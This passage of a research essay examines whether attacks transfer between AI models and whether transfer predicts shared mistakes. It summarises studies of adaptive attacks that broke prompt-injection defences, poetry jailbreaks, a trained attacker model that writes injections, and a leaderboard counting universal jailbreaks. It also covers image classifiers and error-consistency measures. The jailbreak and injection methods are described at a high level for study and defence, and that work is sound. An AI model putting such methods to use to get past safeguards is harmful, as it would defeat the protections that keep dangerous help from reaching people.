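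Real cases are less extreme. On the eight-member ADP ensemble, for example, transferred attacks worked only slightly better than the white-box attack. A better direct attack may also succeed. In the example above, an attacker who knew the scores had been multiplied could divide them by 100 and break the classifier directly.

### Fresh attacks on twelve defences

Developers often test a defence for language models with a fixed list of jailbreaks that worked on earlier models. This tests whether exploits transfer from those models to the defended one. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) instead ran new attacks on 12 defences. The original evaluations had found attack success rates near zero for most of these defences, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

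The researchers used gradient-based search, reinforcement learning (which trains an attacker model by rewarding its successes), a search in which a language model proposes changes, and a competition with over 500 people. For each defence, they adapted the attack they expected to work best.

Two of the defences try to keep an agent focused on the user's request. Spotlighting marks the text that the agent should trust, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the request after any untrusted text. A benchmark's fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against these defences, while the adapted search succeeded more than 95% of the time. Against MetaSecAlign, which trains the model itself to resist planted instructions, the success rate rose from 2% with the fixed attacks to 96% with the adapted search.

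Attackers didn't always need to know how a defence worked. The defence MELON runs the agent twice, the second time without the user's real request, and raises an alarm if both runs take the same action. The search succeeded 76% of the time without any information about MELON and 95% of the time with full knowledge.

This is strong evidence that the defended models are vulnerable to persistent, adaptable attackers. It is weaker evidence that they share one flaw, because the researchers used different attacks and benchmarks for different defences. But some of the weaknesses did look alike. Most of the reinforcement-learning attacks on models trained to resist attacks imitated system-level instructions. The same types of attack also succeeded whether or not a model had one of the prompt-based defences, so those defences seem to have left the original weakness in place.

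### Poems and Go games

Rewriting a request as a poem is a method that needs no search. In *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models* (2025), Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues tested this method on 25 models. Handwritten poems succeeded 62% of the time on average, and poems a language model wrote from a standard instruction succeeded about 43% of the time.

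Because the researchers sent the same poems to every model, a poem that broke two of them was also a shared exploit, even though nobody had designed it to target either one. The averages can't show how often this happened. If two models each fail on 50% of the poems, they may fail on the same poems or on entirely different ones.

Experiments with the board game Go distinguish a shared exploit from a shared weakness to a method more clearly. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a program to defeat the Go AI KataGo. The program won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although amateurs could beat the program. It got KataGo to form a ring of stones, and KataGo did not detect that the ring was about to be captured.

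The unchanged attacker won only a small share of its games against other superhuman programs, so direct transfer was weak. But people could learn the strategy and beat superhuman programs without help from a computer.

*Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) then tested three defences, including training on positions from the attack and using a different network architecture. Some stopped the earlier attackers, but none withstood newly trained ones. Most of the reliable new attacks were again variants of the ring strategy. This is better evidence of a common weakness than the 12 defences provide, because attackers trained separately on differently defended programs kept finding the same kind of mistake.

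### An attacker model on new targets

The Go attacker responds to its opponent, so the "finished attack" that transfers is a program rather than a fixed sequence of moves. Some attacks on language models now work in a similar way. In *Climbing the Hill*, Yin, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to write prompt injections against GPT-5.6-Terra, then used it without further training on six other models. The attacker wrote ten injections for each of 560 test cases.

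| Target | One injection | At least one of ten |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v4-flash-0731 | 71.4% | 95.4% |
| Qwen3.6-27B-SecOPD | 49.0% | 87.1% |
| GPT-6-Luna | 21.4% | 47.3% |
| Muse-Spark-1.2 | 14.2% | 35.5% |
| GLM-5.3-flash | 7.7% | 22.3% |
| Gemini-3.6-flash | 6.6% | 21.8% |

Before training, the same attacker model had never succeeded against five of the targets and had succeeded on 0.2% of cases against Muse-Spark-1.2, even with ten tries. So the training produced a skill that worked on models from several companies.

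This falls between exploit transfer and method susceptibility. The attacker's weights stay the same, as in exploit transfer, but it writes new text for each task, so blocking particular strings wouldn't stop it. The attacker succeeded in 45.0% of cases within ten tries on GPT-5.6-Terra itself, a lower rate than on three of the new targets, so some of those three may be easy to break.

The skill also helped the attacker against new models. After further training against Muse-Spark-1.2, its success rate within ten tries rose from 35.5% to 82.3%. Meta then released Muse-Spark-1.3, which it described as more resistant to prompt injection. The retrained attacker still succeeded in 73.9% of cases without any training on the new version, compared with 22.0% for the attacker before retraining.

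Training the attacker directly against GPT-5.6-Terra had produced a success rate of 0%. Every early attempt failed, so there were no successes to reward. Even if one attempt in 10,000 would have worked, a thousand attempts would all fail about 90% of the time. The attacker reached 45.0% only after training on other models. As with a masked gradient, a researcher who had tried only the direct method would have concluded that the model was robust.

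### FAR.AI's test of four models

*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, tested both kinds of sharing at once by running the same collection of jailbreaks on four leading models in mid-2026. A program made 1,000 of the jailbreaks by randomly combining items from a set of 67 building blocks, such as role-plays, encodings and follow-up messages. One experienced tester made another 500 from the same set.

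The harmful requests covered five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyberattacks. To save money, the researchers first tried each jailbreak on 8 requests in a domain. Those that worked on at least half went on to another 24, and those that passed again faced all 72. A jailbreak counted as universal if it worked on at least 75% of the 72 requests in one or more domains. ("Universal" here refers to requests, not models.)

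| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random ones | Among 500 from the expert | Cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | About $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | About $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200, if one exists |

The costs in the last column are not quite comparable. The figures for Grok and Gemini are average costs per jailbreak found. The lower limit for the other two models is calculated for an attacker who tests one jailbreak at a time, confirms the promising ones and stops at the first success. Under the same calculation, Grok would cost $102 to $206 to break and Gemini $307 to $581, depending on the domain. These ranges exclude biology, where neither model had a universal jailbreak in this calculation. Breaking one of the strong models would therefore cost at least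 24 to 139 times as much as breaking Grok or Gemini. All these estimates assume that the attacker has FAR.AI's tools.

The automated judge probably made the counts too low. Human reviewers found that it missed 23.6% of real successes and wrongly counted 2.3% of failures as successes. If those errors were spread evenly, a jailbreak would have to work on about 98% of requests to reach a measured rate of 75%. In biology, the judge missed a third of real successes, so even a perfect jailbreak would average a measured rate of only 67%. The errors can't be quite that even, because the same test found ten universal biology jailbreaks on an older model, Grok 4.3. Still, finding none on Grok 4.5 is weaker evidence of improvement than it appears.

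Missed jailbreaks probably don't explain the zeros for the strong models. People read 100 replies from each of two earlier models by the same two companies, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, and found no real jailbreaks.

### Did the same jailbreaks break Grok and Gemini?

Of the same 500 expert jailbreaks, 385 were universal on Grok and 231 on Gemini. These add up to 616, so at least 116 jailbreaks must have been universal on both models, and at most 231 could have been. Therefore, between 50% and 100% of the jailbreaks that were universal on Gemini were also universal on Grok, and between 30% and 60% of those universal on Grok were also universal on Gemini. However, a jailbreak may have been universal in different domains on the two models, such as chemistry on one and cyberattacks on the other.

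This doesn't show that Grok and Gemini have an unusual amount in common. If their weaknesses were unrelated, about 178 of the 500 jailbreaks would break both by chance (385/500 × 231), which is well within the range of possible overlaps. Even an overlap above 178 might only mean that some jailbreaks were stronger than others, as in the competitions between AI agents.

Timm and colleagues found that some individual building blocks raised the success rate on both Grok and Gemini in every domain, while others helped only in some domains or on one model and made little difference elsewhere. The expert had not tailored the jailbreaks to any particular model, so a search aimed at Grok or Gemini alone might have found even more.

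### What finding none can show

The zeros for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are informative because hundreds of the jailbreaks that failed on them were universal on Grok. But failure in a limited number of attempts doesn't prove that a model is immune. If 1,000 random jailbreaks all fail, we can be 95% confident that the true share that would work is below about 3 in 1,000. The building blocks could be combined in more than 100 million ways, so a result of zero is consistent with as many as 300,000 universal jailbreaks among them.

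This calculation covers only the kind of jailbreak that FAR.AI tested. Timm and colleagues left out methods that repeatedly revise an attack in response to the target's replies, because running them would have been too expensive in a test of this size. They note that these methods can be particularly effective against the most robust models. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's announcement of the results, therefore states that the zeros do not certify safety.

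The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests leading models, has searched for jailbreaks more persistently. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), it said that it had found universal jailbreaks for every system it had tested, though the time its testers needed had risen from minutes to several hours between model generations. The report predates Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, so it isn't evidence about those two models in particular, but it suggests that even a well-defended model can be broken with enough time and effort.

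The same caution applies to the 12 defences. Nasr and colleagues argue that an experiment can never prove a defence robust, and that the most it can show is that a serious attempt failed to break it. On some of their tests, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time while human attackers collectively succeeded every time, so anyone who ran only the search would have overestimated the defences.

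FAR.AI's test also can't show why the two strong models resisted, because it measured each company's whole system, including the layered defences that Anthropic and OpenAI have each spent more than a year building around their models.

### What a patch achieves

A shared exploit can make many systems fail at once. An attacker who finds one working prompt can send it on the same day to every company that uses a vulnerable model. But once one developer identifies the prompt and tells the others, they can check for it and block it.

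That requires someone to tell them. Gleave writes in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that OpenAI and Anthropic are the only developers of leading models with any concrete route for reporting jailbreaks. A researcher who finds a prompt that works on four companies' models may therefore have no clear way to warn two of them.

If models share a weakness to a method but no single exploit works on all of them, the attacker has to spend time and money on each model, and the first attack may alert the other companies before the attacker gets to them. The extra cost can be small, though. At FAR.AI's averages, finding separate universal jailbreaks for Grok and Gemini would cost about $336. A trained attacker model could reduce the cost further, because what it learns on one target helps with the next.

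Blocking one jailbreak does little against a method that can produce more. If a developer blocked one of the 63 random jailbreaks that worked on Grok 4.5, the other 62 would still work, and the average cost of finding one would rise from $58 to about $59. A patch that left 6 of the 63 working would raise that cost to about $610. The rise in cost therefore measures a patch better than whether the old prompt has stopped working.

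When Timm and colleagues collected their building blocks, they expected developers to have blocked the exact wording of well-known prompts, so they generally kept the underlying idea and wrote a new version.

A shared exploit is the more immediate danger for the bank that requires approval from both models. If the models share only a weakness to the same method, a fraudster may end up with two documents that each fool only one model, and the bank would reject both. The exception is a fraudster who can attack the two models jointly to produce one document that fools both.

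### Whether severity scores count the number of models

Developers also need to decide which jailbreaks to fix first. In 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, published a framework for rating jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. According to Kumari's *Explained* (2026), the ratings are based on what new capability a jailbreak unlocks, how broad that capability is, and how easy the jailbreak is to use and to discover. The number of models a jailbreak works on does not appear to be one of the four factors.

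Other models affect the rating indirectly. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, a jailbreak scores zero for capability gain if it offers nothing beyond what attackers can already get from existing tools or models. This makes sense for rating the harm one model adds. But if a jailbreak already works on one model, breaking a second with similar abilities may add little new capability, so the second model's developer might give the shared exploit a low rating. The framework is a first version, and the Forum is accepting comments on it until 21 December 2026.

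Anthropic had published a similar draft scale in July 2026. Its measure of breadth counts the tasks, targets and types of attack that a technique works on, and again leaves out the number of models. But the final rating can go up when a jailbreak exploits something fundamental that would take a long time to patch. This comes closer to accounting for a weakness to a method, which can remain after any one prompt is blocked.

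0DIN, which analyses and scores jailbreaks, does count models. The formula in 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* is

score = 10 × (0.25 · BV + 0.15 · BM + 0.30 · RT + 0.30 · FD)

where BV is the share of tested companies affected, BM the share of tested models, RT the share of subjects the jailbreak can be adapted to, and FD the average quality of the replies. In 0DIN's example, a jailbreak that affects 3 of 5 companies and 7 of 10 models, adapts to 2 of 3 subjects and produces replies of 80% quality scores 6.95. If it affected only one company and one model, it would score 5.05.

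The formula gives more weight to companies than to models. This fits the concern about simultaneous failure, since models from the same company often have similar weaknesses anyway. But the formula has no term for whether the prompt worked unchanged or had to be rewritten for each model, so two jailbreaks could get the same score even if a simple patch would stop one everywhere and the other would come back in a new form.

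## Whether transfer predicts shared mistakes on ordinary and shifted data

Most of the bank's wrong decisions probably involve poor handwriting or an honest claim that looks odd, rather than fraud. A transfer rate is informative about these cases only if models that share exploits also tend to share ordinary mistakes.

Researchers can test whether transfer predicts shared mistakes by measuring, across many pairs of models, how well attacks transfer between the two models and how many mistakes the models share on data without adversarial changes. If transfer does predict shared mistakes, pairs with more transfer will share more mistakes than expected from their accuracies alone.

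There is some reason to expect transfer to predict shared mistakes. Ilyas and colleagues attribute transfer to fragile patterns that different models learn from the same data, and such a pattern will sometimes lead to the wrong answer even without an attack. The theorem of Fawzi and colleagues doesn't support this prediction, because it assumes that classifiers rarely disagree and derives shared perturbations, not the reverse.

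### Counting shared mistakes

Two accurate models will agree on most inputs even if they have nothing in common. If each is right 80% of the time, independently of the other, both are right on 64% of inputs and both are wrong on 4%, so they match on 68%. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, subtract this chance agreement to get error consistency:

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp), where c_exp = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

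Here p₁ and p₂ are the two accuracies, and c_obs is the share of inputs that the models both get right or both get wrong. A κ of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means that the models are right and wrong on exactly the same inputs. If the two models above are both right or both wrong on 84% of inputs, κ is (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.5.

| | Independent models | Models that match on 84% of inputs |
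|---|---|---|
| Both right | 64% | 72% |
| Both wrong | 4% | 12% |
| Only one right | 32% | 16% |
| Error consistency | 0 | 0.5 |

An error consistency of 0.5 may sound moderate, but here it means three times as many shared mistakes as chance would produce.

Two models with different accuracies can't reach a κ of 1. If one is right 90% of the time and the other 60%, they can be both right or both wrong on at most 70% of inputs, which limits κ to 0.29. κ is also noisy in small samples. With 160 pictures, two unrelated models at 80% accuracy would often score anywhere between about −0.15 and 0.15.

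The formula corrects for each model's accuracy but not for some pictures being harder than others. Suppose half of all pictures are easy and each model gets 2% of them wrong, while the other half are hard and each model gets 38% wrong. Both models are 80% accurate overall. Even if their mistakes are independent within each half, they will both be wrong on about 7% of pictures, and κ will be 0.20. So a positive κ doesn't show that two models have a special link, just as a high transfer rate between two agents may only show that some attacks are stronger than others.

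### Sixty-nine classifiers on ordinary photographs

The best evidence comes from the 69 ImageNet classifiers that Hwang and colleagues compared using SAT, their similarity score based on transfer. They averaged the outputs of every pair, 2,346 pairs in all, and measured how far this lowered the error rate on ordinary photographs:

error reduction = 1 − (error rate of the pair) / (average error rate of its two members)

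Pairs with higher SAT gained less from being combined. The correlation was −0.31.

This is indirect evidence about shared mistakes, because combining two models helps only when one is right and the other is wrong. Suppose each model is wrong on 20% of pictures and, when only one is right, the pair gives the right answer three times out of four. If both models are wrong on 4% of pictures, as expected if their mistakes are independent, the pair is wrong on 12% (the 4%, plus a quarter of the 32% on which only one is right). If both are wrong on 12%, the pair is wrong on 16%. More shared mistakes therefore mean a smaller gain, as long as the right model tends to be the more confident one. If the pair gave the right answer only half the time when the models differed in this way, it would be wrong on 20% of pictures in both cases.

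SAT uses only pictures that both models classify correctly, so shared mistakes on ordinary photographs can't count toward the score. The correlation therefore doesn't follow from how SAT is defined.

The correlation of −0.31 is also weak, with SAT accounting for about 10% of the variation in error reduction. The reported p-value of around 10⁻⁵⁴ assumes that the pairs are independent, but each classifier appears in 68 of them. SAT also doesn't correct for weak targets, so some of the correlation could come from models that are easy to fool and add little to any combination.

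Hwang and colleagues measured shared mistakes more directly, by counting the photographs that every model in a group got wrong. They had already sorted 69 classifiers into ten clusters by SAT. Groups drawn from more clusters had fewer photographs that every member got wrong, and their averaged answers were more accurate. The classifiers were all about equally accurate, so differences in individual accuracy probably explain little of this. Network design could explain a lot, because the clusters largely follow the type of network. A convolutional network and a transformer may differ in their adversarial weaknesses for one reason and in their ordinary mistakes for another.

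Comparing copies of a single design helps a little with this problem. The kinds of pairs with lower average SAT gained more from being combined. Pairs of different designs gained most, followed by copies of one design with different training methods, then copies with different starting weights. The pattern therefore also appears within a single design, although changing the training method can affect many things besides transfer.

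Hwang and colleagues also report a high correlation between SAT and the number of pictures that two models misclassify in the same way. The attack caused those mistakes, so the result supports the finding of Waseda and colleagues that transferred attacks tend to produce the same wrong label, but it provides no evidence about unaltered photographs.

One of their smaller experiments suggests that the two kinds of similarity can develop at different times. They compared a network trained on CIFAR-10 for 180 passes through the data with earlier versions of itself. After 20 passes, SAT was already 4.46, which corresponds to a transfer rate of about 86%. The early version presumably still made many ordinary mistakes that the finished network didn't, but it already had most of the weaknesses an attacker could exploit.

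### Outlines, silhouettes and borrowed textures

The bank will also receive claims unlike those its models learned from, such as forms from a new country or photographs from a new kind of phone. Distribution shift is a difference between a model's training data and the data it receives in use. It is natural when it comes from changes in the world and synthetic when someone produces it on purpose, for example by adding noise. Models make more mistakes under shift, and two models that are nearly always right on familiar data may fail differently on unfamiliar data.

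No published study seems to measure both transfer and shared mistakes under natural shift for the same pairs of models. The closest work on shared mistakes is by Geirhos and colleagues, who used synthetic shifts and no attacks. They gave 16 convolutional networks and ten people three kinds of altered picture: line drawings, black silhouettes, and pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. Each network or person chose one of 16 categories for each picture.

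Any two networks tended to fail on the same pictures. On the pictures with borrowed textures, ResNet-50 and CORnet-S, a network designed to resemble the primate visual system, had an error consistency of 0.711, whereas pairs of people averaged 0.331. On line drawings, the highest score was 0.793, between DenseNet-121 and ResNet-18, which have different designs and very different depths. Chance probably inflated that score, since it is the highest of many and rests on only 160 drawings. Consistency was somewhat higher within families of networks, but it was high between families too.

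Transfer in Hwang and colleagues' experiments depended heavily on the designs of the two networks. If networks make similar mistakes on shifted pictures whatever their design, the transfer rate won't help much in predicting those mistakes. The two studies used different networks, though, and the 16 older convolutional networks are more alike than a collection that includes transformers. A wider range of models might show more variation in both transfer and shared mistakes.

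People and networks made very different mistakes. On the pictures with borrowed textures, ResNet-50's error consistency with people was 0.068, and that of AlexNet, a much older and less accurate network, was slightly higher at 0.080. An adversarial example that fools several networks also usually looks normal to people. This fits the idea that systems that share exploits also tend to share mistakes. But people differ from networks in almost every respect, so the comparison doesn't help the bank choose between two networks.

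Geirhos and colleagues argue that two systems that work in the same way should make the same mistakes, but they caution that shared mistakes can also come from systems that work differently. They compare this to two sorting algorithms that always produce the same list by different steps. High error consistency therefore does not guarantee that an attack will transfer, because the attack may depend on how a system produces its output.

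### Photographs that fool more than one network

An attacker can fool a network with an unaltered photograph. ImageNet-A contains real photographs selected because they fooled a ResNet-50, and many of them fool other networks too. This resembles transfer, except that the search is through existing photographs instead of small changes to a picture.

Networks share mistakes on natural pictures, but selecting pictures that one model gets wrong makes the overlap look more meaningful than it is. In the earlier example with easy and hard pictures, each model is wrong on 20% of all pictures. If a researcher keeps only the pictures that the first model gets wrong, 95% of them will be hard. The second model will be wrong on 36% of them, almost twice its usual rate, even though the two models have no special link.

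ImageNet-A contains no attacks built on a model's gradients, so it can't show whether pairs of networks with high attack transfer also misclassify more of the same photographs. Researchers could test this by collecting the photographs that each of many networks misclassifies, measuring how often the other networks misclassify each set, and comparing the resulting matrix with an ordinary transfer matrix. Both matrices would need a correction for weak target networks, which misclassify many images whichever network the images came from.

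### Mistakes caused by noise

*Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) connects attacks and distribution shift most closely. It argues that adversarial examples exist because classifiers make mistakes on noisy pictures, and that a classifier must make almost no mistakes under heavy noise to be robust to attacks.

A linear model shows why errors on noisy pictures and vulnerability to adversarial examples go together. Suppose normally distributed random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 per pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1, makes the model misclassify a picture 1% of the time. The decision boundary is then 2.33 standard deviations from the picture, or 0.233 units. For a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels, the noise has a typical length of about 39 units. An attacker who knows the right direction can therefore cause an error with a change less than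 1% as long as random noise that rarely causes one.

This connects one model's weakness to attack with the same model's mistakes under noise. Two models with high transfer won't necessarily fail on the same noisy pictures. For two linear models, the effects of random noise on their scores have a correlation equal to the gradient alignment, R. In the earlier example of two linear models with an alignment of 0.05, attacks transferred almost every time because they added up a slight agreement over many pixels, which random noise doesn't do.

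Suppose we add enough noise to a picture that each of those models misclassifies 5% of the noisy copies (this takes a standard deviation of about 0.25 per value, ignoring the limits of the pixel scale). If their mistakes were independent, both models would be wrong on 0.25% of the copies. With an alignment of 0.05, both are wrong on about 0.31%, and error consistency is about 0.01. The transfer rate is close to 100%, but the models share almost no mistakes beyond those expected by chance.

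Error consistency would be higher over a whole collection of pictures, because noise affects some pictures more than others. Real networks also aren't linear. But the example shows that models can have a high transfer rate and still make independent mistakes, even under a kind of shift closely related to attacks. Gradient alignment might predict shared mistakes under noise better than the transfer rate does.

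### Robust models and models trained to differ

If shared exploits and shared mistakes have the same cause, changing one should change the other. Adversarial training offers a way to test this, because it seems to make models' remaining weaknesses more alike. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) compares which parts of the input different classifiers are sensitive to under attack. The similarity was consistently positive between robust classifiers, even those with different designs, but near zero when at least one of the pair was an ordinary classifier. Transfer followed the same pattern. Among robust classifiers, plain PGD attacks transferred about as well as OPS, an attack designed to transfer.

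Hwang and colleagues found a less striking result. Five ResNet-18 networks with different kinds of adversarial training had an average SAT of 3.15, or a transfer rate of about 23%, slightly below the figure for ResNet-50 copies trained by different ordinary methods. But robust models are hard to fool with any attack, and SAT doesn't correct for this, so it may understate how much the robust networks have in common. The data and designs also differed.

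*A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way* (2021) found that targeted attacks built on convolutional networks made slightly robust by a modest amount of adversarial training transferred well to ordinary networks, including transformers. The paper concludes that a slightly robust network relies on features that overlap with those of every ordinary network tested, whereas no ordinary network overlaps substantially with all the others. If transfer predicted shared mistakes, a slightly robust network should also share unusually many mistakes on ordinary data with all of these networks. That would be easy to check using only the networks' predictions on an ordinary test set.

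Taori and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, found that robustness to synthetic changes, including attacks, often brings little or no robustness to natural shift. This suggests that adversarial training can remove many of a model's weaknesses to attack without much changing its performance on new photographs. However, the finding doesn't test whether transfer between two models predicts the mistakes they share, because after such training the models could make as many mistakes as before but make more of them on the same pictures.

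Training models to have different gradients is the opposite intervention. Adversarial examples transferred far less between members of Yang and colleagues' DVERGE ensembles than between members of ordinary ensembles. If the training had also made the members' ordinary mistakes more independent, averaging their answers should have helped more, but DVERGE was slightly less accurate on unaltered pictures than an ordinary ensemble. This result is inconclusive because the training may have made each member less accurate and hidden a gain from greater diversity. Comparing the members' error consistency would separate the two effects.

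Low transfer seems more likely to go with different mistakes when the models rely on different patterns and the shift affects only one of those patterns. For example, in a digit experiment by Tramèr and colleagues, attacks didn't transfer between a linear model, which relied on a digit's shape, and a quadratic model, which relied on two altered pixels in the centre. Both models made too few mistakes on familiar digits for a useful comparison. But if the centre pixels were random, the linear model would do about as well as before, while the quadratic model would be guessing. Their mistakes would then have almost nothing in common, and the failure to transfer would have been a useful early sign of that difference.

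In *Evading the Simplicity Bias*, Teney and colleagues (2021) trained a set of models with a penalty for similar gradients, so that the models would rely on different patterns. Some of them generalised better to shifted data than an ordinary model. This is good evidence that gradients can reveal differences between models that accuracy on familiar data does not. It is weaker evidence for transfer rates in general, since researchers usually compare models that were not trained to differ.

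### Language models' wrong answers

Error consistency treats two wrong answers as agreement even when they are different. That matters for language models, which researchers often test on multiple-choice questions with several wrong options. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, proposed a measure called CAPA, which counts only matching answers and uses the probabilities that the models give to each option. It has the same form as κ, but with

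c_obs = average over questions of Σ p₁(o) · p₂(o)

c_exp = p̄₁p̄₂ + (1 − p̄₁)(1 − p̄₂) · average of 1 / (number of options − 1)

where p₁(o) and p₂(o) are the probabilities the two models give to option o, and p̄₁ and p̄₂ are the average probabilities they give to the correct option.

The two models with 80% accuracy and an error consistency of 0.5 are both wrong on 12% of questions. If every question has four options and the models are always certain of their answers, their CAPA depends on how often they choose the same wrong option. It is 0.45 if they do so on 9% of questions and 0.31 if they do so on 4%. For the bank, which cares only whether both models wrongly approve a claim, CAPA and error consistency are equivalent as long as the models give yes-or-no answers without probabilities.

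Goel and colleagues found that language models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, also found that models' errors are substantially correlated. With more capable models, the bank may therefore see fewer mistakes but benefit less from adding a second model.

Part of the trend in CAPA could come from confidence. CAPA is based on how often two models would agree if each picked its answer at random according to its probabilities, so even identical models score low when they are unsure. On questions with two options, two copies of a model that is always 90% sure and right 90% of the time would score 0.39. If more capable models are also more confident, CAPA would rise even if the overlap in their top answers didn't. Confidence probably doesn't explain the whole trend, because Goel and colleagues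 report consistent trends with other measures.

They also found that similarity affects how models judge one another. Nine language models marked free-text answers from 39 models to 8,707 questions, without seeing the correct answers, and gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves. After a correction for the answering model's accuracy, the correlation between similarity and marks was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. In one case, a large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a large Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version (51% against 41%). Shared mistakes could therefore be a bigger problem if the bank used its second model to check the first model's reasoning than if the two worked separately.

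None of this involves jailbreaks, and no study seems to compare these measures with jailbreak transfer. The closest result is the loose relationship that Angell and colleagues found between transfer and similar activations, which are a different measure from shared wrong answers.

### Why a failure to refuse differs from a factual error

The case for a link between transfer and shared mistakes is weaker for jailbreaks than for image attacks. An adversarial example makes a classifier fail at its ordinary task, so an attack and an ordinary mistake both put an image on the wrong side of the same decision boundary. A jailbroken chatbot may still be doing its ordinary task well, since its failure is to give a correct and detailed answer to a request it should have refused.

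The two kinds of failure probably also start at different stages of training. A language model gets most of its factual knowledge and misconceptions from pretraining on a large body of text. Developers usually then train it to refuse harmful requests, using a much smaller set of examples. Subtracting the refusal direction from a model's activations makes it answer more harmful requests but gives it no new facts.

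If two companies started from the same open model and trained it to refuse in different ways, their products would probably share many factual errors. Jailbreaks that depend on gaps in one company's refusal training would fail on the other's product. If the companies instead started from different models and used the same refusal examples, their products would probably share fewer factual errors and more jailbreaks. In practice, the effects of the original training and the refusal training overlap, since jailbreaks have carried over from open models to fine-tuned versions of them.

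Ability can move jailbreak transfer and shared mistakes in opposite directions. A model that can't decode a cipher will resist a cipher jailbreak but fail at harmless tasks written in that cipher. Filters can also block a jailbreak without changing any factual answers. In FAR.AI's test, hundreds of jailbreaks that were universal on Grok 4.5 failed on Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, but that is no reason to think the three models get different questions wrong.

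Prompt injection may be a better guide to ordinary mistakes than jailbreaks are. An agent that obeys a planted instruction has confused information with a command, and it could do the same without an attacker. A claimant might write "please pay this today" on a form, or attach an old email that asks the reader to forward it. If planted instructions transfer between the bank's two models, both may also mishandle documents like these. That is a fairly narrow kind of shared mistake, and the transfer wouldn't show whether both models misread the same handwriting.

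### How to test the link

A decisive test for image classifiers would use perhaps 60 models of similar accuracy but with varied designs, training data and training objectives. Researchers would build attacks on each model, try them on all the others, and subtract the success rate of random noise. They would then correct for strong source models and weak target models to isolate the transfer specific to each pair.

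They would measure mistakes on separate pictures, including ordinary photographs and photographs with natural shifts, such as new cameras, places and years. With 10,000 pictures per shift, the sampling error in κ would be about 0.01. To correct for difficulty, they could estimate how hard each picture is from the other 58 models' answers. They could then count how many more mistakes the two models shared than their accuracies and the pictures' difficulty would predict.

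The main result would be the correlation between these two corrected figures, both across all pairs and among pairs with the same type of design and the same training data. Sixty models make 1,770 pairs, but the pairs are far from independent. Researchers could therefore test the correlation by shuffling the models' names in one of the two matrices many times and counting how often the shuffled matrix gave a correlation at least as large.

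A correlation wouldn't show that transfer and shared mistakes have a common cause, so the researchers should also intervene. They could train some ensembles to reduce transfer and others with a different penalty that lowers accuracy by the same amount. If models in the low-transfer ensembles then shared fewer mistakes under natural shift than models in the others, that would be strong evidence of a link. If transfer fell but the shared mistakes stayed the same, the bank would have little reason to use transfer as a guide to everyday errors.

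The bank can run both models on past claims and count the mistakes they share. Even if transfer is clearly linked to shared mistakes, measuring it would be useful to the bank only if it improved predictions for claims unlike any the bank has seen. The test should therefore also check whether transfer predicts shared mistakes under a new shift better than error consistency on ordinary data does.

Researchers could apply four kinds of refusal training separately to each of four base language models, producing 16 models. They would then measure jailbreak transfer and shared factual errors for all 120 pairs, of which 24 would share a base model, 24 would share refusal training, and 72 would share neither. If the two kinds of failure have separate causes, factual errors should overlap most between models with the same base model, and jailbreaks should transfer best between models with the same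 refusal training. If both kinds of failure depend mainly on the base model, a transfer rate could be a reasonable warning of shared factual errors.
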